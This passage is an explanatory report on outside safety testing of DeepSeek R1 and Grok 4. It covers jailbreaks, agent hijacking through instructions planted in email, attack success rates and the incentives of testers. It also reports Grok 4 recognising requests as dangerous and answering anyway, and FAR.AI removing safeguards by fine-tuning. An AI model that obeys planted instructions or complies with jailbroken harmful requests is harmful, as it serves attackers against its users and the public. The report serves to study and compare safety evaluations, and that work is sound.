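# What outside testers found in frontier AI models released without external safety testing

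## Models released without outside testing, and who tested them afterwards

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Before releasing one to the public, its developer normally tests what the model can do and how easily someone could use it to cause harm. The developer usually publishes the results in a model card (some companies say "system card"), a report on the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Some developers also let people outside the company test the model's safety before release, which is called external pre-deployment testing.

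Two prominent models came out in 2025 with no published sign of outside safety testing before release. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January, and Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 in July. Security firms, academics and others tested them after their release.

### What testers can see, and what developers can still change

An outside tester needs the developer's cooperation to test a model before release. To check whether the model refuses dangerous requests, the tester needs to send it questions, ideally in the version customers will get. A version that doesn't refuse is better for measuring what the model could do for someone who gets past the refusals, because a refusal hides whether the model could have done the task. To judge the developer's own tests, the tester needs internal documents and people to question. The tester also needs enough time before launch and the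 right to publish.

How much access developers give outside testers is still in dispute. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors" at the company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes a pilot that appears much more restrictive. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports wider doubts about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence.

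Outside testers don't need permission to test a model after its release. With most commercial models, they get the same access as any customer, so they test the real product but can't see how it works inside. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, they can also run the model on their own machines, repeat a test as often as they like and alter the model to see what changes. R1 is open-weight, so in this respect its post-release testers had better access than many people who test closed models before launch.

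The bigger difference between testing before and after release is what the developer can still do about a bad result. Before release, it can retrain the model, add protections, delay the launch or cancel it. After release, the options depend on where the safeguards are. Model-level safeguards are refusal behaviour trained into the model, so changing them requires more training. System-level safeguards are filters and classifiers that the company running the model places around it, for instance to catch a dangerous request before the model answers. A company that runs its own model can change these for every user at once. It can also rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before the user's first message.

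xAI did exactly that in the days after Grok 4's launch. Users had found that Grok 4, when they asked what it thought about something, sometimes searched for Musk's opinion first. According to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, the company answered that it had "tweaked the prompts" and posted the details publicly.

Developers can't make such repairs to copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. If testers find a flaw after release, the developer can publish a safer version, but anyone who has the flawed one can keep using it and decide whether to add any filters.

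### DeepSeek R1, January 2025

R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek (2025) announced it on 20 January 2025 and released its parameters the same day under the MIT License, which lets anyone copy, modify and sell them. A chat website and a paid interface for programmers also went live that day, as did six smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. The announcement covers benchmark scores, licence terms and prices, but doesn't mention safety testing.

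DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical paper released with the model, does describe safety *training*. R1's last training stage was a round of reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rates the model's answers and training nudges the model towards the higher-scoring ones. Part of the score was for harmlessness, judged on both the model's written-out reasoning and its final answer. According to an expanded version of the paper, DeepSeek built the safety scorer from 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. DeepSeek used general (non-reasoning) data and the associated scores only in the final 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use risked teaching the model to exploit flaws in the scoring.

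The January paper does not measure whether the safety training worked. It reports results on about twenty benchmarks, in areas such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge, but none of them tests safety. The only effect of the safety training it quantifies is a lower score on a Chinese factual quiz. R1 scored 63.7%, below DeepSeek's previous model, mainly because the training led it to refuse some of the questions. The paper puts its score without the safety training at over 70%. The six smaller models had no reinforcement learning, so they did not go through the harmlessness stage.

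*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an academic study of R1 done after its release, says that the model "has not undergone extensive safety training". That wording allows for some safety training, so it is compatible with DeepSeek's account of a short stage at the end. DeepSeek published no safety results of its own with R1 and no sign that an outsider had tested the model before release. It may have run or commissioned tests privately, so the evidence doesn't support the claim that it "skipped" outside testing, only that it published none.

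### Grok 4, July 2025

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, through services that it ran itself. It published no model card. Eight days later there was still none, and Nolan got no reply from the company on whether one existed or would follow. xAI had never joined the 2023 White House commitments, under which several of its rivals promised safety reports for their major releases. But it had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and these include a promise to be transparent about a model's capabilities and about how the company had assessed its risks.

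Al-Sibai's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal* collects public objections from researchers at two of xAI's competitors. Boaz Barak of OpenAI pointed to the missing model card and the lack of any information about safety evaluations, and thought it "unclear if any safety training was done". Samuel Marks of Anthropic wrote that Google and OpenAI had been late with their own reports but had at least done something to assess safety before deployment and document the findings, while "xAI does not".

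The reply came from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and advises xAI. He called it "false" that the company had run no "dangerous capability evals", meaning tests of whether a model could help with things like building weapons. His reply didn't include any results, the names of the tests, or the names of the people who had run them.

These statements conflict less than they seem to, because Marks was complaining about both testing and documentation, while Hendrycks was defending only the testing. xAI may well have tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities and told nobody what it found. Outsiders would then still be unable to tell whether the tests were any good, or whether the results called for stronger safeguards, a question Nolan quotes Marks as raising. Hendrycks also did not mention an outside tester. "Skipped" therefore has the same limited meaning for Grok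 4 as for R1, except that someone close to xAI has said that internal tests took place.

### Jailbreaks, agent hijacking and the attack success rate

Most post-release evaluations of these models looked for one of two weaknesses. One is susceptibility to jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help its safety training should make it refuse. Suppose a developer has trained a model never to reveal how stage magicians do their tricks. If the model refuses a plain question about a card trick but explains the trick in full when the user asks for a short story about a magician's apprentice, the request for the story is a jailbreak.

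Agent hijacking is an attack on an AI agent, a model that can act through tools such as an email account or a web browser. The attacker plants instructions in data that the agent will read, so that it does the attacker's task instead of the user's. For example, a user asks an agent to summarise the morning's email, and one message from a stranger contains an instruction to send a greeting to an outside address. If the agent sends the greeting, the stranger has hijacked it. According to CAISI's *Technical Blog*, by the US government's AI evaluation centre, agents have this weakness because developers combine trusted instructions and untrusted data in a single input, with no firm line between them.

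Studies of both weaknesses usually report an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that succeed, or of harmful requests that the model fulfils. Each study counts this differently. CAISI tested agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from October 2024, and counted a success whenever the agent completed the attacker's task. The strongest attack already in the public test set succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and its British counterpart then designed new attacks for this model and tried them on tasks they had held back, where they succeeded 81% of the time. In another experiment they attempted five different hijackings, and the average success rate rose from 57% with one try each to 80% with 25. The model was the same throughout, so an attack success rate means little unless the reader knows who designed the attacks and how many tries they had.

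*o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares R1 with OpenAI's o3-mini. Its academic authors believe that a policy-violation check, which catches unsafe requests, played a crucial role in protecting o3-mini. If they are right, part of the gap they measured came from o3-mini having a system-level safeguard that R1 lacked.

### Who does the testing, and what they stand to gain

Security vendors were quick to test R1. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) lists Enkrypt AI, Adversa AI, Chatterbox Labs and Cisco's Robust Intelligence, which worked with the University of Pennsylvania. All four companies reported serious weaknesses, and all four sell AI testing or protection, so an alarming result about a famous model is good advertising for them. That is a reason to check how they chose their attacks and comparison models, though it doesn't make their numbers wrong.

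Academics want publishable findings, and being first makes a finding easier to publish. The same paper describes itself as the first safety evaluation of R1 in Chinese, as far as its authors know. Academics too can have ties to developers. For example, the group that compared R1 with o3-mini had already written an "early testing report" on o3-mini.

Nonprofits often have a cause. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, publishes an index that grades AI companies. Nolan reports that in the summer of 2025 the institute found that none of the major companies was dealing adequately with the risks. Other nonprofits test models directly. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some of these evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of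 the movement's members and funders regard advanced AI as a grave danger, so an evaluator from that background may expect to find danger. It may also depend on the developers for access, which could make it more lenient.

Individual testers usually have the least commercial interest in what they find. One of the first tests of Grok 4 came from an anonymous user of LessWrong, an online forum for discussing AI risk, who concluded that the model had "no meaningful safety guardrails". An anonymous tester gains little beyond attention on the forum, but has no institution to check the work and no professional reputation at stake. Employees of rival companies are an exception because they have a conflict of interest. Barak, who works for one, acknowledged this and said that the criticism was "not about competition".

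Governments have the most power to demand access, but they also have their own interests. In the US, this testing is the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. According to the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI makes voluntary agreements with AI developers and leads evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses the AI systems of "adversaries" for security flaws, hidden backdoors and foreign influence. CAISI has a commercial mission too, which is to help "ensure U.S. dominance of international AI standards". That makes it hardly a neutral judge of Chinese models, though its measurements of them may still be correct.

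### One government body, three names

CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department announced the new name in June 2025, and the institute was using it when it evaluated DeepSeek's models. News stories from autumn 2026 refer instead to CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes as a Commerce Department unit with a role in testing frontier systems before deployment.

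The centre that NIST now calls CAISSI "until recently was called the U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation", according to an Associated Press story of 8 November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). NIST used the new name on 24 November when it announced a draft guide from "NIST CAISSI", *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which uses "SI" in place of "AI". The change very likely follows from President Trump's decision to officially rename artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence", which TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reported at the end of September. The Associated Press also reports that officials have asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, which worries critics who want its findings kept free of politics.

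## Three views of what the tests show

Outside testers got both R1 and Grok 4 to help with requests that the models should have refused. Hardly anyone disputes this, but people disagree about what it shows. Some think the developers neglected safety work and should have caught these failures before release. Others think the scores reflect the testers' methods and interests as much as the models. Still others accept the scores but doubt that they matter, because they think refusals do little to prevent serious harm. Several of the people below hold parts of more than one view.

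### Neglected safety work

The case against xAI is that Grok 4 hardly needed a jailbreak to answer harmful requests. In *xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails*, the anonymous LessWrong tester acknowledged that every major model has jailbreaks, so finding one more would have proved little. But Grok 4's reasoning often labelled a request as dangerous, and then the model answered anyway, so the tester concluded that the problem was not a failure to recognise harmful requests. The tester inferred that xAI had done little serious red-teaming (attacking its own model to find weaknesses) before release, and guessed from the speed of development that the company had put safety second.

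The weak safeguards that outsiders found don't prove that xAI failed to test the model. xAI could have tested it, disliked the results and released it anyway, or built protections that didn't work. In the comments under the post, someone who appears to be the tester wrote that xAI did mean its classifiers to catch such requests, but that they worked poorly. Each of these explanations, including a failure to test, reflects badly on xAI.

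Marks, of Anthropic, called xAI's release of Grok 4 "reckless" because the company had published no documentation, which left outsiders to discover the model's behaviour for themselves. His example, in Nolan's account, was Grok 4's tendency to look up Musk's opinions. His argument doesn't depend on guessing what xAI did in private.

Barak at OpenAI made the comparison with DeepSeek explicit, writing that even R1 "at least sometimes requires jailbreak". *AI #125*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter on AI, reproduces the thread. Barak also argued that everyday safety failures are relevant to catastrophes because dealing with either takes "the same muscles". In both cases a company has to test for risks, publish the results, look for remedies and monitor the model after release. He argued that companies that don't practise this while the stakes are fairly low won't be able to do it when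 the stakes are high.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that stress-tests AI systems, makes the case against DeepSeek. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) examined V4-Pro, a much later model than R1. The model refused every harmful request they made plainly but complied with almost every one they made through a jailbreak. *Security Stress Test* calls such a model "superficially compliant", since anyone who tried only the plain requests would have judged it safe. One of the jailbreaks had been circulating on social media since DeepSeek's previous model and still worked unchanged, so DeepSeek could have found the weakness by trying it. The researchers want developers to test for such weaknesses before release because they can't repair downloaded copies afterwards.

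Still, a company can do its job properly and fail because nobody knows how to succeed. The writer Sarah Constantin raised this possibility in a thread that Zvi quotes, after an earlier version of Grok praised Hitler. She said xAI may have been careless, in which case boycotts and bad publicity are a reasonable remedy and the episode has no wider lesson about AI. Or perhaps no company knows how to stop a model from misbehaving in surprising ways, which would be a reason for more research and for caution about where people rely on AI at all. Zvi thinks both are true, because the full problem is unsolved but the part xAI got wrong was much easier.

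The same question applies to the jailbreak results, and the obvious way to answer it is to compare these models with others. If rival models refuse the requests that Grok 4 or R1 accepts, under the same conditions, then carelessness is the more likely explanation. If they all accept those requests, probably nobody has solved the problem.

### The testers' methods and interests

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that attack success rates often can't support the claim that one system is safer than another. Their analogy is a medical trial that compares the share of patients alive after two years on a new drug with the share alive after three years on the old one. Enrolling more patients would not make that comparison valid.

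They set two conditions for a fair comparison: the two rates must estimate comparable quantities, and each must do so accurately. A study breaks the first condition if, for example, it counts the best of many attempts against one model and a single attempt against another. It breaks the second if the person or program judging the answers keeps mistaking harmless ones for harmful ones. The authors all work at Microsoft, which sells its own AI products, but their argument doesn't favour any particular developer. It sets out what a tester has to establish before saying that R1 was less safe than its rivals, but it doesn't show that R1 was as safe as they were.

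Arguments about CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek are much angrier. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford calls the evaluation a "political hit piece disguised as science". He discloses that he makes open models himself, including "uncensored" ones. He doesn't deny that DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak than American ones, and attributes the difference to a smaller budget for safety training. He objects to the choice of comparison models, to private benchmarks that nobody else can check, and to what he sees as a deliberate blurring of the difference between sending data to DeepSeek's servers in China and running the model on one's own computer. He concludes that the evaluation was industrial policy, meant to protect American companies from a free competitor.

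The way officials presented the work supported his case. In NIST's announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called DeepSeek's models "adversary AI" and said the report showed that American AI "dominates". Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* reports that Representative Darin LaHood hoped the report would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. Divyansh Kaushik of the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies told Axios that the findings confirmed old warnings about Chinese models, and likened the situation to "Huawei on steroids", a reference to the Chinese telecoms company. LaHood and Kaushik accept that the safeguards are weak, but they want to keep Chinese models out, while Barak and FAR.AI want better testing.

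CAISI itself was more careful. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*, it acknowledged known methodological limitations in its measurements and said it was not claiming that any model was superior in general. One can accept CAISI's measurements and reject Lutnick's summary of them. Hartford's argument about motive can't show that the measurements are wrong. His argument about missing comparisons could be more serious, because if American open-weight models turned out to be just as easy to jailbreak, the finding would apply to open-weight models in general and reveal little about DeepSeek or China.

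Commercial testers face a different suspicion, that they use test results to sell products. In *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, Schulhoff describes a typical sale, though he admits his account is partly speculation. A security company runs its automated attack tool on a customer's model and produces a list of alarming answers. When the customer asks what to do, the company sells it a filter. Schulhoff, who ran a large public competition in attacking AI models, says such tools succeed against every model, so the customer learns nothing about its own model from their success. He also thinks the filters are poor, because vendors usually test them on a fixed set of attacks written for other models, and they fail once attackers adapt to them. Schulhoff sells red-teaming courses and services, so he too has a financial interest.

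If he is right, a security firm's announcement in early 2025 that it had jailbroken R1 was predictable. It would be more informative to know how much easier R1 was to jailbreak than other models under the same attacks, a comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues say is often done badly. Schulhoff considers such testing pointless except when the companies that build frontier models do it, because only they can stop a model from producing harmful information in the first place. On that point he is closer to Barak than his title suggests.

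### Whether refusals matter

Normal Tech's *AI safety is not a model property* argues that harm usually depends on context the model doesn't have, so even a perfectly measured refusal rate might be a poor guide to danger. Someone who wants a phishing email (a message that tricks people into, for example, giving up a password) can ask a model for an ordinary-looking email and add the malicious part themselves. The model could only prevent this by refusing to write emails at all, including honest marketing. Normal Tech says much the same about biological weapons. A refusal blocks the easiest step, which is finding information that is already on the internet. The harder steps are getting materials, growing the organism without killing it or infecting oneself, and spreading it.

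Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, noted in August 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all begun to say that their most powerful models might substantially help extremists make biological weapons. Until a few months earlier, AI companies had said that their models lacked such abilities. A company that says this can no longer argue that its model is safe because it lacks the ability. It has to rely on safeguards, so it matters whether they work. This change concerns biology and does not affect the point about emails.

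Schulhoff points out that anyone can download an open-weight model and get it to do whatever they want. R1's refusal rate therefore hardly matters for a determined person with some technical skill. It matters more for people who use the model on a website or in an app without modifying it.

Careful developers have trouble with refusals too. Anthropic released its Fable model in 2026 with caution that Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* considers justified, but people apparently jailbroke it shortly afterwards. Marcus, in *Trump asks the impossible of Anthropic*, thinks every guardrail so far has been either too strict or too lax. In his opinion, society must either restrict language models until something better comes along or "live with consequences". People who believe that models will never refuse reliably can therefore be indifferent to refusal tests, or opposed to releasing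 the models at all.

### The LessWrong exchange on negligence

The most direct dispute over whether refusals matter took place in the comments under the Grok 4 post. One commenter asked people to stop confusing "brand safety" with the causes of existential risk, meaning the risk that AI wipes out humanity or permanently takes control from it. The commenter argued that the danger of a system built like today's depends almost entirely on how capable it is, and that training it to refuse ugly requests has no bearing on whether a future version could overpower everyone. If xAI deserved blame, in the commenter's view, it was for building frontier models at all. The commenter also suspected that training models to be harmless makes them slightly worse at helping people supervise other AI systems.

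Another participant accepted that capability matters more, but thought xAI was still negligent compared with other companies because its model would explain how to make a nerve agent. The first commenter disagreed, arguing that it isn't negligent to leave out a measure that does nothing to reduce the risk, and called such measures "safety theater".

A third participant gave the best reply, which was based on xAI's own position. xAI says that Grok 4 robustly refuses harmful requests, and that these safeguards, rather than any lack of ability, prevent its misuse for biological and chemical weapons. If the safeguards don't work, the participant argued, xAI has failed at a basic safety task it set itself, and either doesn't understand this or is lying about it. The participant agreed that it would have been a better sign if xAI had dismissed such measures as theatre, but xAI hadn't done so.

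This reply works even for someone who thinks refusals are worthless, because it relies on a standard that xAI chose. But it holds only if the safeguards failed while xAI was claiming that they worked. The post's tests alone can't establish that, because xAI added some protections afterward. Establishing it would require tests of the safeguards that xAI was describing.

The exchange also covered harms far less severe than extinction. The apparent tester worried most about how easily a suicidal person could get instructions for self-harm, and thought even imperfect resistance from the model would make this somewhat harder. The first commenter saw no serious harm in the example under discussion and preferred a model that answers directly. Zvi expected the lack of any check on suicide methods to get someone killed unless xAI fixed it quickly. Someone who thinks refusals are useless against an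 AI takeover could still want them for users in crisis.

Some people who worry mainly about future systems still want to keep testing refusals. Stein-Perlman believes that almost all the risk comes from models more powerful than today's, but he thinks current safeguards show whether a company is honest and on track. This is because stopping misuse by paying customers is much easier than preventing misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its makers didn't intend, so trouble with the easier task is a bad sign for the harder one. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on his newsletter AI Lab Watch, describes xAI's plan for preventing misuse as disappointing but "much less important" than its thin plans for misalignment.

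### Open release as scrutiny

Hartford also defends DeepSeek in a way the other critics don't. He regards publishing a model's parameters as a way of opening it to inspection, and calls a model that people run on their own machines more "auditable" than any cloud service. For example, he says readers can run the model at home, watch the network traffic and see that nothing leaves the computer.

That is a good answer to fears of spying, at least when people run the model locally, but a weaker one on refusals. Access to the parameters lets outsiders test how a model behaves, but somebody still has to do the testing, and by then the model is public. Hartford seems to accept part of this. He tells anyone building a product to test whichever model they choose and add their own filters, which in effect moves the duty to test from the developer to everyone who uses the model.

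### Where they part

Part of the disagreement is about how weak the safeguards were. A model that answers plain requests is stronger evidence of neglect than one that complies only when jailbroken. Barak thought R1 did better than Grok 4 here because it sometimes needed a jailbreak, but he also called it easy to jailbreak. The validity of the scores matters just as much. Hartford's best argument would fail if R1 did far worse than comparable open-weight models under identical attacks, and the best argument for blaming DeepSeek in particular would fail if R1 did about the same.

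They also differ on whether earlier testing would have helped. FAR.AI's reused jailbreak suggests that even a simple check can find something, while Fable's case suggests that caution before release doesn't prevent jailbreaks afterward. The answer depends partly on whether a developer would have acted on bad results, so it matters how xAI and DeepSeek responded once outsiders had published some. A company that fixes a flaw as soon as it hears of it may not have known about it before, but it can't claim ignorance if its next model has the same flaw. The commenter who considers refusals irrelevant to existential risk could accept any answer without changing position, because that person would instead measure how capable the next model will be.

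## How easily DeepSeek R1 gave way to jailbreaks

On 31 January 2025, eleven days after R1's release, Cisco announced that its researchers had jailbroken the model on every harmful request they tried. The 100% success rate quickly made headlines. Academic groups tested R1 with other methods that winter and spring and mostly found lower success rates, and DeepSeek eventually published its own figures. All these results are for the original R1 and its rivals of early 2025.

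### Fifty requests from HarmBench

Researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful requests in seven categories. The 50 covered six categories of harm, including cybercrime, misinformation and illegal activities.

For each harmful request, the researchers used a program to search for a jailbreak that would get R1 to help. The attack success rate was the share of requests for which the program found one. A score of 100% therefore means that it found a jailbreak for every request, not that R1 helps everyone who asks for something harmful. Cisco didn't state how many tries the program had.

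They ran every model at temperature 0. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is, and at 0 the model should give much the same answer each time it gets the same input, which makes results easier to reproduce. Software checked whether the model had refused, and people verified the jailbreaks. The assessment cost less than $50 in total.

Five other models went through the same test. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 gave way on 96% of the requests, according to Tangermann's *DeepSeek Failed Every Single Security Test, Researchers Found*. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave way on 36%, according to Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*. OpenAI's o1-preview, the only other reasoning model in the test, gave way least often, on 26%. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro fell between Claude and Llama, as SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek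 Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* shows.

Cisco wrote that R1's result "contrasts starkly with other leading models", which had shown "at least partial resistance". That is fair for o1-preview, which resisted 37 of the 50 requests. Llama resisted only two, which is two more than R1. In a test this small, that difference could easily be luck, so the test is not good evidence that R1 was weaker than Llama. Commenters on Cisco's post made much the same complaint.

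Cisco credited o1-preview's score to its "guardrails", but didn't say whether it ran R1 on its own machines or through DeepSeek's service, which has a filter. If o1-preview had a filter and R1 didn't, Cisco compared a complete product with a model alone. Cisco also had a commercial interest in the results. Its summary ends by recommending that companies use third-party guardrails, and the test method resembled the one in its own AI Defense product.

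### What the academic tests found

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* also used HarmBench, and its results show that the jailbreaks mattered. When R1 received 200 of the requests without a jailbreak, an automatic classifier judged 30% of its answers harmful. The rate varied by topic, from about 5% for harassment to 46% for chemical and biological weapons and drugs and 59% for misinformation. DeepSeek's V3, an ordinary chat model built on the same base as R1, gave harmful answers to 18% of the requests. A small Llama model did so for 13.5%, and Google's small Gemma 2 for 0.5%.

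The testers then had R1 write jailbreaks for the requests and tried them on all four models. R1's rate rose to 72.5%, and the other three finished between 66% and 76%. Gemma had refused almost every request when asked plainly, but it was no safer than R1 against the jailbreaks.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, got similar results with jailbreaks from a public collection. The group included researchers from Cisco, which paid for part of the work, but the results were less dramatic than Cisco's own. R1 gave way to 74% of the jailbreaks, compared with 85% for V3 and 82% for Llama 3.3. OpenAI's o3-mini did best but still gave way to 57%.

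o3-mini's lead was much larger when the researchers asked for something harmful outright. In one exercise they told each model to trick a simulated victim, played by another model, over several messages. o3-mini made no attempt in 95% of the 200 conversations, while R1 and V3 both tried in all of them. R1 was also better at it, with an average score of 2.9 out of 5 for its powers of persuasion and related skills, against 2.2 for V3. An attack success rate misses this difference, because it counts a clumsy harmful answer the same as a skilful one.

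*o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* put 1,260 unsafe prompts to both models, varying the topic, writing style and kind of persuasion, and confirmed 151 unsafe answers from R1 (12%) and 15 from o3-mini (1.2%). This tenfold gap needs careful reading because the paper used one of DeepSeek's six smaller models in place of the full R1, which was too big for the researchers' hardware. OpenAI's filter also rejected 45% of the prompts, apparently before they reached o3-mini.

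The same researchers had earlier put these prompts to GPT-4 and GPT-4o, when OpenAI had no such filter. Their automatic judge flagged 59 of GPT-4's answers and 79 of GPT-4o's as unsafe, compared with 161 from the small R1. By that measure, R1 gave two to three times as many unsafe answers as OpenAI's models, a clear difference but far less than tenfold.

Language made a large difference too. For *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models*, Ying, Zheng and colleagues (2025) wrote 3,100 test cases in Chinese and English, based on China's security requirements for generative AI services. Unsafe answers therefore included those that violated "core socialist values", as well as those that discriminated or infringed people's rights. When asked plainly, the full R1 gave unsafe answers about 22% of the time in Chinese and 62% in English, averaged over four categories. V3's averages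 were 9% in Chinese and 13% in English, so most of the language gap was specific to R1.

When Ying and colleagues added jailbreaks, V3 gave way more often than R1, the reverse of their order without jailbreaks. V3 gave way 95% to 100% of the time in many categories, while R1 typically did so 80% to 95% of the time. Some other Chinese models did far better. Hunyuan gave way only 1.9% of the time on average under the same kind of attack.

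Researchers at FAR.AI instead removed models' safeguards by training them further. In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) call R1's guardrails "illusory and easily removed". They conclude the same about GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku, closed models that customers could fine-tune. The weakness was therefore not limited to R1 or to open-weight models.

### DeepSeek's own figures

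DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Fortune's request for comment on the Cisco test (Dyos, 2025, *Researchers say they had a '100% attack success rate' on jailbreak attempts*). Around the same time, however, it fixed another problem after researchers told the company they had extracted its system prompt, SecurityWeek reports.

DeepSeek came closest to replying to the outside tests in a safety report in the expanded version of *DeepSeek-R1*, which uses some comparison scores collected in April 2025. DeepSeek randomly combined its own test questions with 2,232 jailbreak templates and had GPT-4o judge the answers. Without a filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to 25% of the plain questions and 86% of the jailbroken ones. The share rose from 18% to 36% for V3 and from 14% to 30% for Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from another Chinese developer. R1 compares worse with other open-weight models in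 these results than in any of the outside tests.

DeepSeek's filter cut the share of unsafe answers R1 gave to jailbroken questions to 4%. The filter uses a list of keywords to pick out conversations that might be unsafe, then has V3 check those against written safety rules to decide whether to withdraw the answer. The drop came with many refusals, as the filtered service rejected 87% of the jailbroken questions. DeepSeek recommends that anyone who offers R1 to the public add a similar system. By DeepSeek's own figures, the filter gave users of its service strong protection against these jailbreaks, but people who ran the downloaded model without a filter had very little.

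DeepSeek rates the bare model's safety as "moderate" and comparable to GPT-4o's. That comparison roughly holds for the plain questions, where GPT-4o gave unsafe answers 22% of the time, but not for the jailbroken ones, where it did so 30% of the time. The 30% figure includes the effect of any filters OpenAI had in place. DeepSeek also blames R1's poor HarmBench score partly on requests for copyrighted material such as song lyrics. *Thoughtology* left copyright out and still found R1 less safe than the models it was compared with.

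The table shows how often jailbreak attacks succeeded. Where the source is clear on this, the rates are for the model without DeepSeek's filter. The attacks and judges differ between rows, so the rates can usefully be compared only within a row.

| Study | R1 | V3 | Llama | OpenAI reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | 100% | not tested | 96% (Llama 3.1) | 26% (o1-preview) |
| *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* | 72.5% | 66% | 76% (small Llama 3.1) | not tested |
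| Zhou and colleagues | 74% | 85% | 82% (Llama 3.3) | 57% (o3-mini) |
| Ying and colleagues | typically 80–95% | often 95–100% | not tested | not tested |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | 86% | 36% | not tested | 12% (o1) |

R1 gave way to most jailbreaks in each of these studies, and an OpenAI reasoning model did better in every study that included one. It is much less clear whether R1 was worse than other open-weight models. The outside comparisons with Llama mostly support Hartford's defence of DeepSeek, since R1 did about as badly as Llama in two of them and somewhat better in the third. The strongest evidence against him is DeepSeek's own test, where R1 did far worse than both V3 and Qwen2.5.

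### Whether cheap training was to blame

Cisco's suggested explanation was that DeepSeek's "claimed cost-efficient training methods" may have "compromised its safety mechanisms". It named three of these methods: reinforcement learning, having the model check its own reasoning, and distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's output. Further down, Cisco drops the "may" and states that R1's small budget "comes at a different cost: safety and security".

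Cisco's results can't support either version. Meta trained Llama 3.1 differently, and it scored almost as badly. OpenAI's o1-preview also reasons step by step, yet it had the best score in the test. Distillation is unlikely to explain the full R1's score, because by Cisco's account DeepSeek used it to make smaller models from R1. The six models differed in too many ways, including developer, size and filters, for anyone to identify one cause.

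Comparing R1 with V3 is more informative, since DeepSeek built both on the same base model. On plain requests, both *Thoughtology* and Ying and colleagues found R1 less safe. Zhou and colleagues found the opposite on a broad set of 5,694 prompts based on government rules and company policies, with 52% of R1's answers safe against 39% of V3's. On their cybersecurity tests, however, R1 did worse than V3. Under jailbreaks, R1 did better in two of the table's four comparisons and worse in the other two. Reasoning training may well have made R1 more willing to answer plain harmful requests, but its effect on jailbreaks is uncertain. Even a clear result wouldn't show whether low-cost training weakened safety, because V3 was also known for being cheap to train. Ying and colleagues suggest, only as a possibility, that V3's low-cost training neglected safety.

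The evidence on distillation is better because DeepSeek made one of its smaller models by training Llama 3.3 on R1's output, so Zhou and colleagues could compare the same model before and after. Its share of safe answers fell on all four of their tests with plain harmful requests. In the test of whether a model would misuse a tool for running code, for example, it fell from 70% to 43%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that distillation reduced safety in every test, but in their jailbreak test the distilled model gave way less often than the original Llama, to 75% of the jailbreaks rather than 82%.

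They think the training may have weakened some of Llama's safeguards, which earlier research had shown can happen unintentionally. DeepSeek didn't give its small models any harmlessness training afterwards, which might have restored those safeguards. Distillation therefore probably made these models less safe, but that explanation doesn't apply to the full R1.

Too little safety training explains the full model's weakness to jailbreaks better than a small budget does. Both Zhou and colleagues and *Thoughtology* lean towards this explanation. *DeepSeek-R1* puts the cost of training R1, excluding the base model, at about $82,000, or $294,000 with the earlier experimental model and data preparation included. At that cost, DeepSeek could have afforded much more safety training, though money alone would not have fixed the scoring flaws that led the company to keep the last stage of training short.

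## What testers found in Grok 4

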